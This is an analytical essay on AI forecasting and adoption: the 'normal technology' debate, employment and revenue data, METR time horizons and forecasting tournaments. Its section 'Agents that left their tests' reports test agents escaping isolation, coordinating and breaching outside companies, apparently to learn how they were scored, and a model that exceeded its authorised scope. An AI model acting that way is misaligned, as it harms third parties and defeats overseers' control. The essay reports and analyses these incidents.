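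*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that short readings did not significantly change how AI experts rated the importance of the subject either. A few paragraphs may be too little to change anyone's mind, however much they already know.

Political messages had clearer effects on policy views. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on invented political statements about AI and automation, run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These changes are modest given that 64% of the control group already wanted intervention. Only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction, less than the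 third who would have been right by guessing among the three answers.

### Explaining how the models work

The closest test of the insiders' complaint about the next-word phrase is an experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they showed American adults without specialist knowledge of AI one of three videos, each up to five minutes long. One explained how language models generate text, another presented the models as tools, and the third presented them as companions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, including reasoning, remembering and having intentions.

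The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The mechanical explanation had no clear effect on these ratings, but people who saw it felt more positive about language models than people who saw nothing, and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people, who also answered factual questions with the help of prewritten responses from GPT-4o. Those who had seen the mechanical explanation were less likely to follow a response that contradicted itself. Learning how a model works seems to have made them more careful without making them think less of its abilities. But the participants rated mental capacities within minutes of watching a single video, and they were not asked to predict AI progress. Years of hearing the next-word phrase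 from commentators who use it dismissively might have a different effect.

### Using a model, and using the best one

Direct experience of AI might change people's views more than an explanation would. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The users felt their jobs were no more at risk, had a more positive view of AI and were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

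VandeHei and Allen describe nearly the opposite, that those who use AI most are the most afraid. The 2023 version of ChatGPT helped people improve an email, judge two arguments and answer questions about a difficult text, and it may have seemed too limited to replace them. Seeing AI do one's own job may feel different. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

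None of these experiments tests Karpathy's explanation that the two sides disagree because they use different models. The research on how people generalise makes it plausible. If mistakes change people's minds more often than successes, and mistakes on easy questions count most against a model, one silly answer from a free chatbot could keep someone's expectations low for a long time. But people who pay for the strongest models or use them at work also tend to have more technical jobs and more interest in AI, so simply comparing them with other users would not isolate the effect of the model.

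To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use either a free chatbot or the strongest available agent, and later ask both groups what AI can do. The choice of tasks would matter a great deal, because both systems can tidy up an email, and a participant who needed nothing harder might never notice which one they had.

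## The ordinary-technology thesis and the evidence from use

Someone can know exactly what the best AI agents do and still expect them to change society slowly. The fullest defence of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades. They also described the AI of the time as normal technology and recommended treating it as a tool that people can and should control.

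"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and argues that its case for slow effects would hold even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". It does not argue that models merely repeat patterns from their training data, so results such as GPT-6 Astra's proofs hardly affect its thesis.

### Speed limits between a model and its effects

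Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the products that companies build with them. "Adoption" is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. "Diffusion" is the wider spread of its use, which can require changes to companies, customs and laws. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan gives an example from programming, in which developers put a language model into a code editor and individuals then use the editor to make simple apps.

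A method can be ready long before a product is safe to use. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not let the cars learn from millions of real crashes. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to work out the details again for each industry, or even each company.

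Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions by predicting what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as committing a crime or making an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The health software company Epic tried something more complex to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its tool did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

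Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that people adopted AI unusually fast. By August 2024, within two years of generative AI's first mass-market release, 40% of American adults used it, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive, while chatbots were free or cheap to try, and most people used them so rarely that generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI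 made those hours about 25% more productive.

### How a tenfold gain becomes a gain of a third

A simple calculation shows how a bottleneck limits the effect of a very good tool. Suppose AI makes 30% of a job ten times faster and does nothing for the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 + 3 = 73, so the job as a whole is 100/73, or 1.37, times faster. In general:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

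Here *p* is the share of the job that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI did its 30% of the job instantly, the whole job would be only 1.43 times faster. Better models that do the same part of the job therefore soon add very little speed overall.

But *p* can change too. If AI speeds up 80% of the job tenfold, the whole job becomes 3.6 times faster, and at 99% it becomes 9.2 times faster. Insiders who expect AI to take over entire jobs are in effect expecting *p* to approach 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to whatever machines cannot yet do, so some of the work will always proceed at human speed. The formula does not show which of them is right. It also assumes that the job stays the same, while the history of electric factories suggests that the largest gains come from redesigning the work.

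### Control without a perfectly obedient machine

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the fear that people will lose control of AI. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that people have always gained power by using tools. An AI system should therefore be compared with people who have AI to help them. They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

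Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a person must approve every action an AI system takes, which would cancel most of the benefit. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it while it runs, limit its access to what it needs, and build in automatic shutoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They also expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying, and because a system would have to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. They left military AI out of their analysis.

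### Clarifications and critics

The word "normal" has caused much of the disagreement about the thesis. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), objected that something on the scale of electricity seems "pretty abnormal". His title also understates the thesis, since Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the industrial revolutions and said that he and Kapoor were not AI sceptics. Watters also rejects the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), part of a lecture series for critics of AI in education.

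Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that its social effects are unpredictable. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that most observers had been surprised by AI companions and by the harm chatbots did to some users' mental health. They also found it strange that interest in their thesis surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall.

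*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the ordinary-technology essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but many investors would like the opposite to be true, and what either group wants is not evidence of whether the essay is right.

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed reply. Two weeks before the essay appeared, the group had released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within about two years. In the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, starting with slow diffusion. He thought the dispute depended largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. They explained in their guide that the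 main obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so no improvement in a system's design would remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement was achieved.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. They agreed that until strong AGI arrived, AI would be a normal technology and would spread fairly gradually as industries came to trust it. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all", and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed in that case.

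Some of these people had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years, and had not found one. This makes the thesis harder to test. If a firm is slow to adopt AI in 2026, that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it also fits the view of the *AI 2027* team, who expect slow adoption at any time before strong AGI. Slow adoption is mainly evidence against predictions of immediate upheaval.

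### Firms, software and profits

In August 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, discussed US Census Bureau data on businesses. On the same survey question, the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six points a year, it would take almost ten years to reach 80%. But new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is also probably higher than the share of firms using it, because most American firms are very small.

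Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This is roughly what one would expect if companies are still fitting AI into old ways of working, as factories first did with electric motors. The unchanged share doesn't prove that AI achieves little, because a firm whose competitors also use AI may have to pass its savings on to customers, and a firm that already reported an effect could have doubled it without changing the 37%.

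Programming is the best place to look for large effects, since the tools are good and programmers like them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If one treats the first two figures as increases in speed, the formula implies that coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity is not the same as faster work. The download figures suggest another bottleneck, since faster programming does not give people more time to try new software.

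These results could also explain why the programmers in METR's surveys report enormous gains while outsiders see little change. A developer may really be producing code at nearly three times the old rate, but customers see only a third more releases and do not use most of them.

### Revenue and code written by AI

The AI companies' revenue is harder to reconcile with slow change. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source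 says* (2026), which relies on a single unnamed source. Even if these figures are somewhat too high, such fast growth in spending shows that customers are using the tools.

Together the two companies were taking in more than $105 billion a year, some of it from abroad. That is equal to about a third of one percent of the American economy's annual output of roughly $30 trillion. The revenue shows that some customers adopt AI very quickly, but not that the economy as a whole has adopted it.

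Fast growth in the number of users can also hide how little they do with a product. A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then began to select the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. This supports Karpathy's view that many people were judging AI by its weaker versions, since for months users had to select the better ones from a menu.

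The clearest case of rapid adoption is inside the AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That change took little more than a year, whereas factory owners took decades to reorganise around electricity. It shows how fast adoption can be when there are almost no obstacles, but few employers are so well placed. Anthropic makes the tool, its staff believe in it, and no regulator has to approve the code.

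Writing 80% of the code also doesn't mean doing 80% of the work, which includes deciding what to build and checking that it is right. In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If accurate, this is the most important figure for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

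Outside tests have been less favorable. *At a glance*, AI as Normal Technology's index of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays and research, lists one from August 2026 with the phrase "can't yet do open-ended AI research" in its title. In the underlying study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor have an interest in defending their thesis, as Anthropic does in selling its product. But the result fits the bottleneck argument, since the agents failed at the part of research that isn't coding.

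Nearly all the evidence for rapid change in this dispute comes from companies that would profit from it. The Census and McKinsey figures also rely on firms' own reports, but a firm has little to gain by understating its AI use to the Census Bureau, and may exaggerate it to a consultant. The finding on software releases is the least exposed to this problem, because outsiders can count public releases.

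### Agents that left their tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

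In another such case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations since April during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These incidents fit poorly with the ordinary-technology thesis. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society time to respond. But no one, including Hugging Face, had deployed these agents. OpenAI was still testing them, so the harm occurred without a slow process of adoption first.

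The essay's argument about trust doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a company to shut down and redesign any system that failed in less critical settings, long before giving it real responsibility. In this case, the test was the less critical setting, and the agents caused damage from inside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already narrowed the thesis in a different respect. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI is normal at all. He accepted their account of the labour market but not their confidence about risk. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their arguments about jobs and risk are separate. The argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".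 Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and they warned that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. However, they were writing about human attackers, not about attacks that nobody ordered, such as the one on Hugging Face.

The response to the incident fits Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis better. The remedies were mostly familiar, such as stronger isolation and closer monitoring, and it took no new science to see that OpenAI had lacked them. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that companies would have good reasons not to sell AI they could not control, although shelving a product does not make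 it safe to test.

### Jobs

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, it should appear in employment figures. Thompson described an American economy with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan cite his summary in their reply to him, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026.

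The best-known evidence on the other side concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford named their study after the canaries that miners once used to detect gas, because beginners may be the first to suffer. Their August 2026 update found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

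The two findings are compatible, because an occupation can grow while employers hire fewer beginners. Part of the gap may have causes other than AI, such as a hiring slump at technology companies that had earlier hired too many people, so it does not show that 19% of these young people lost their jobs to AI. But if AI caused much of the gap, it has measurably affected one group of workers within four years of ChatGPT's release, far sooner than the comparison with electric factories would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had always allowed for exceptions, and in 2025 they mentioned that copywriters and translators had already lost many jobs.

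### Observations that would separate the two views

AI research is the most informative test because the two sides make different predictions about it. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI systems fully automate the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect another bottleneck, such as a shortage of real-world data, to limit progress. If the share of research that AI leads keeps rising steeply, the bottleneck argument will look strong if new models arrive only a little faster, but weak if they also improve several times faster. Outsiders would need to measure both AI's share of research and the pace of model improvement, and they currently depend on the companies for data on AI's share.

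Another test would be how long dangerous or regulated work takes to change after AI becomes able to do it. If hospitals, courts or air traffic controllers handed important decisions to agents within two or three years, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. The number of hours people spend using AI would also be a better measure than the number of people who have tried it. If AI handled half of all working hours by 2030, few people would call its adoption slow.

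A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls Narayanan setting an easier test. He reportedly said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents come close for programmers. For everyone else, a suitable task is booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as dependably as a travel agent, an example from the joint statement published by Asterisk. None of the signatories would have been very surprised if AI still could not do that reliably by the end of 2029.

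Both camps seem to have expected some advances to come later than they did. The same statement says that AI would be unable to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, and that in early 2029 it would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. GPT-6 Astra has since solved open mathematical problems in runs of up to 72 hours without human guidance, although mathematics needs no laboratory, so it is debatable whether this is what the signatories meant by science.

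Narayanan and Kapoor have paid more attention to the possibility that a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, could prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs. In November they and a colleague announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still maintain that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will.

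The ordinary-technology thesis risks becoming impossible to refute, because it holds until something abnormal happens. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that many readers find it almost tautological. They agree that strong AGI within a decade would refute it, which is useful, but that test may not give an answer until 2035. Figures on AI's share of research and of working hours could give one much sooner, if someone without a stake in the result collected them.

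## Benchmark trends and the forecasts scored against them

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about how fast AI will change society. Benchmarks more directly measure how fast the models improve, which is a separate matter. Since 2021, several groups have forecast benchmark results, and comparing those forecasts with the actual results can show whether well-informed people tended to expect too little progress, as insiders claim, or too much.

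### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's test results as a length of human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
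|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction hardly affects the trend, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows enough to offset a 20% reduction in less than six weeks.

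Estimates of the doubling time depend a good deal on the start date used. In METR's January data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the fastest by 17. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months, which multiplies the horizon by eight in a year.

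Then METR ran short of tasks that were long enough. It considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. METR's measurements therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most paid work, and the horizon shrinks quickly as one asks for more reliability. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, or at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. A curve of the kind METR fits has this form:

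chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, *b* is about 0.84. The same curve reaches 90% success at about 70 minutes and 99% at about four minutes. Few data support the curve at such short lengths, so the four-minute figure is only an illustration. But a company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred should plan for tasks far shorter than the 50% horizon.

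The choice of success rate matters less for the speed of the trend. If *b* stays the same from one model to the next, the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% all double at the same rate. The AI Security Institute estimates that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for the 50% horizon.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Scores on two very hard benchmarks rose even more abruptly. In the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules and goals of small game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading models. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September.

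*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a second score for Astra from the same day, 99.9%. The 62.7% came from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare different companies' models. The 99.9% came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with earlier models, but the 99.9% may be a better guide to what customers can get, since they also use the model inside a harness. The gap between the two scores is larger than Claude Opus 5's entire score in July, so someone comparing results from different harnesses could easily mistake the effect of a new harness for an improvement in the model.

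Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that had defeated every other model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers. Astra did much worse on problems that were still unsolved, with an official score of two on the 68 open Erdős conjectures.

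The two FrontierMath scores also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and introduced a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, so the early score may have been too low. But even if wrong answer keys had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the best model of July 2025 would have scored less than 10% on the rest.

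Contamination, by contrast, makes scores too high, because the model's training data include the test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, has both contamination and faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. In September Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed".

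### Forecasts of the MATH benchmark

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. Forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind could win small prizes for accuracy. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model could then solve 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it was 50.3%.

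They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (57.1% forecast, 67.5% achieved), and slightly underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos. They overestimated progress on only one of the four benchmarks, the one that measured robustness. It tested image recognition on deliberately altered pictures (70.4% forecast, 66.6% achieved).

The result on MATH depended on a single model, Minerva, which its developers announced on the day of the deadline. The best score one day earlier was about 7%, so the forecasts would have been too high if the question had closed then. But the forecasters had considered a score anywhere near 50% extremely unlikely, and they predicted only 52% for the summer of 2025. A question Barnett (2021) posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed at the start of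 2025 with an answer of 94.8%.

Forecasters who had learned from the first year did better in the second. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own forecasts alongside those of other forecasters. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. But the crowd's later MATH forecasts were too high, with the median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* ending at 76.3%. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result. Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5% looked low, since combining two existing techniques should already give about 74%.

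A reader who had taken part in the Hypermind contest commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. Early access to results is the clearest kind of insider advantage. It makes insiders better at forecasting the next few months, but doesn't necessarily help them forecast the next ten years.

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters' large underestimates began with language models' gains in mathematics and general knowledge from 2022.

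### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the largest early test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

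By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the chances that each group had assigned to the AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
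|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasting researchers often grade such probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. AI reached the Olympiad gold standard in time, so the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. If it had not, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25 in either case.

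The squared error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is *c*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

(*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The average score is lowest when *p* equals *c*, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of a gold-standard result were 30%, a forecast of 30% would score 0.21 on average, the experts' 8.6% would score 0.26, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.29. These averages are much closer together than the scores on the actual outcome, so one event is weak evidence about a forecaster. Even a forecaster who is right to say 2.3% will see the event happen in about one of every 43 cases.

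However, the superforecasters missed in the same direction on all four questions, which is harder to attribute to bad luck. The three benchmark rows have to be read differently from the Olympiad row. If they give the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have said 50%. On that reading, the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was almost perfect, while the superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU was a bad miss. The four questions are also related, because a single family of models was improving on all four tasks.

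Some of the superforecasters' errors came from not following the news. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which had raised the record to 50% around the time of their first forecasts. Many of the AI experts probably knew about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their estimates in later stages, but the estimates were still too low.

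Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters', but the climate specialists' less accurate. The AI experts' better record may therefore reflect enthusiasm for their subject as well as knowledge of it. There were also few AI experts; only nine gave a date for "advanced AI" in Hadshar's analysis, for example.

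Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. This somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's advice to trust the trendlines.

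The tournament's most ambitious AI questions remain open until 2030. The superforecasters saw a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts saw a 9% chance. The cost of a training run had already exceeded the tournament's estimate for the most expensive run by 2024 when *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* appeared.

### LEAP's first results

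LEAP, the institute's later panel, began in 2025, but some of its forecasts are already out of date. In the spring 2026 survey, all three groups' median forecasts for METR's 80% horizon by the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast for December and close to those of the other two groups.

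The median expert forecast a rise from the starting value of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours, which implied doubling about every seven months. This is slightly slower than METR's average since 2019 and much slower than the recent rate. The experts apparently either expected growth to return to its older pace or allowed for the chance that METR would test few new models before the deadline.

The experts missed by more on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported soon afterwards that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, and that the question could no longer resolve below that. But the set contains only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best models before it had each solved one, for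 a total of three different problems. The forecast was clearly wrong, but the advance that experts had expected to take five years amounted to a handful of problems, so it is a poor measure of how much the models had improved.

Murphy and colleagues reported median forecasts for the best FrontierMath score in 2030 of 75% from experts and 50% from the public. Both already look far too low, since GPT-6 Astra has passed them on the hardest tier. The forecasts may also cover the easier tiers, but a model is unlikely to do much worse on those. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* instead reports that 23% of experts thought the benchmark would be solved by 2030. LEAP gives the same figure for its scenario of rapid AI progress, so AIgazine may have confused the two questions.

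According to the same article, experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving or significantly helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Claude supplied key steps of the proof that the Lean community certified in November 2026. If LEAP's organisers count this proof, the experts' forecast scores 0.64. The public gave the event a higher chance and so came closer. They may have anticipated the progress better than the experts did, or known less about how hard these problems are.

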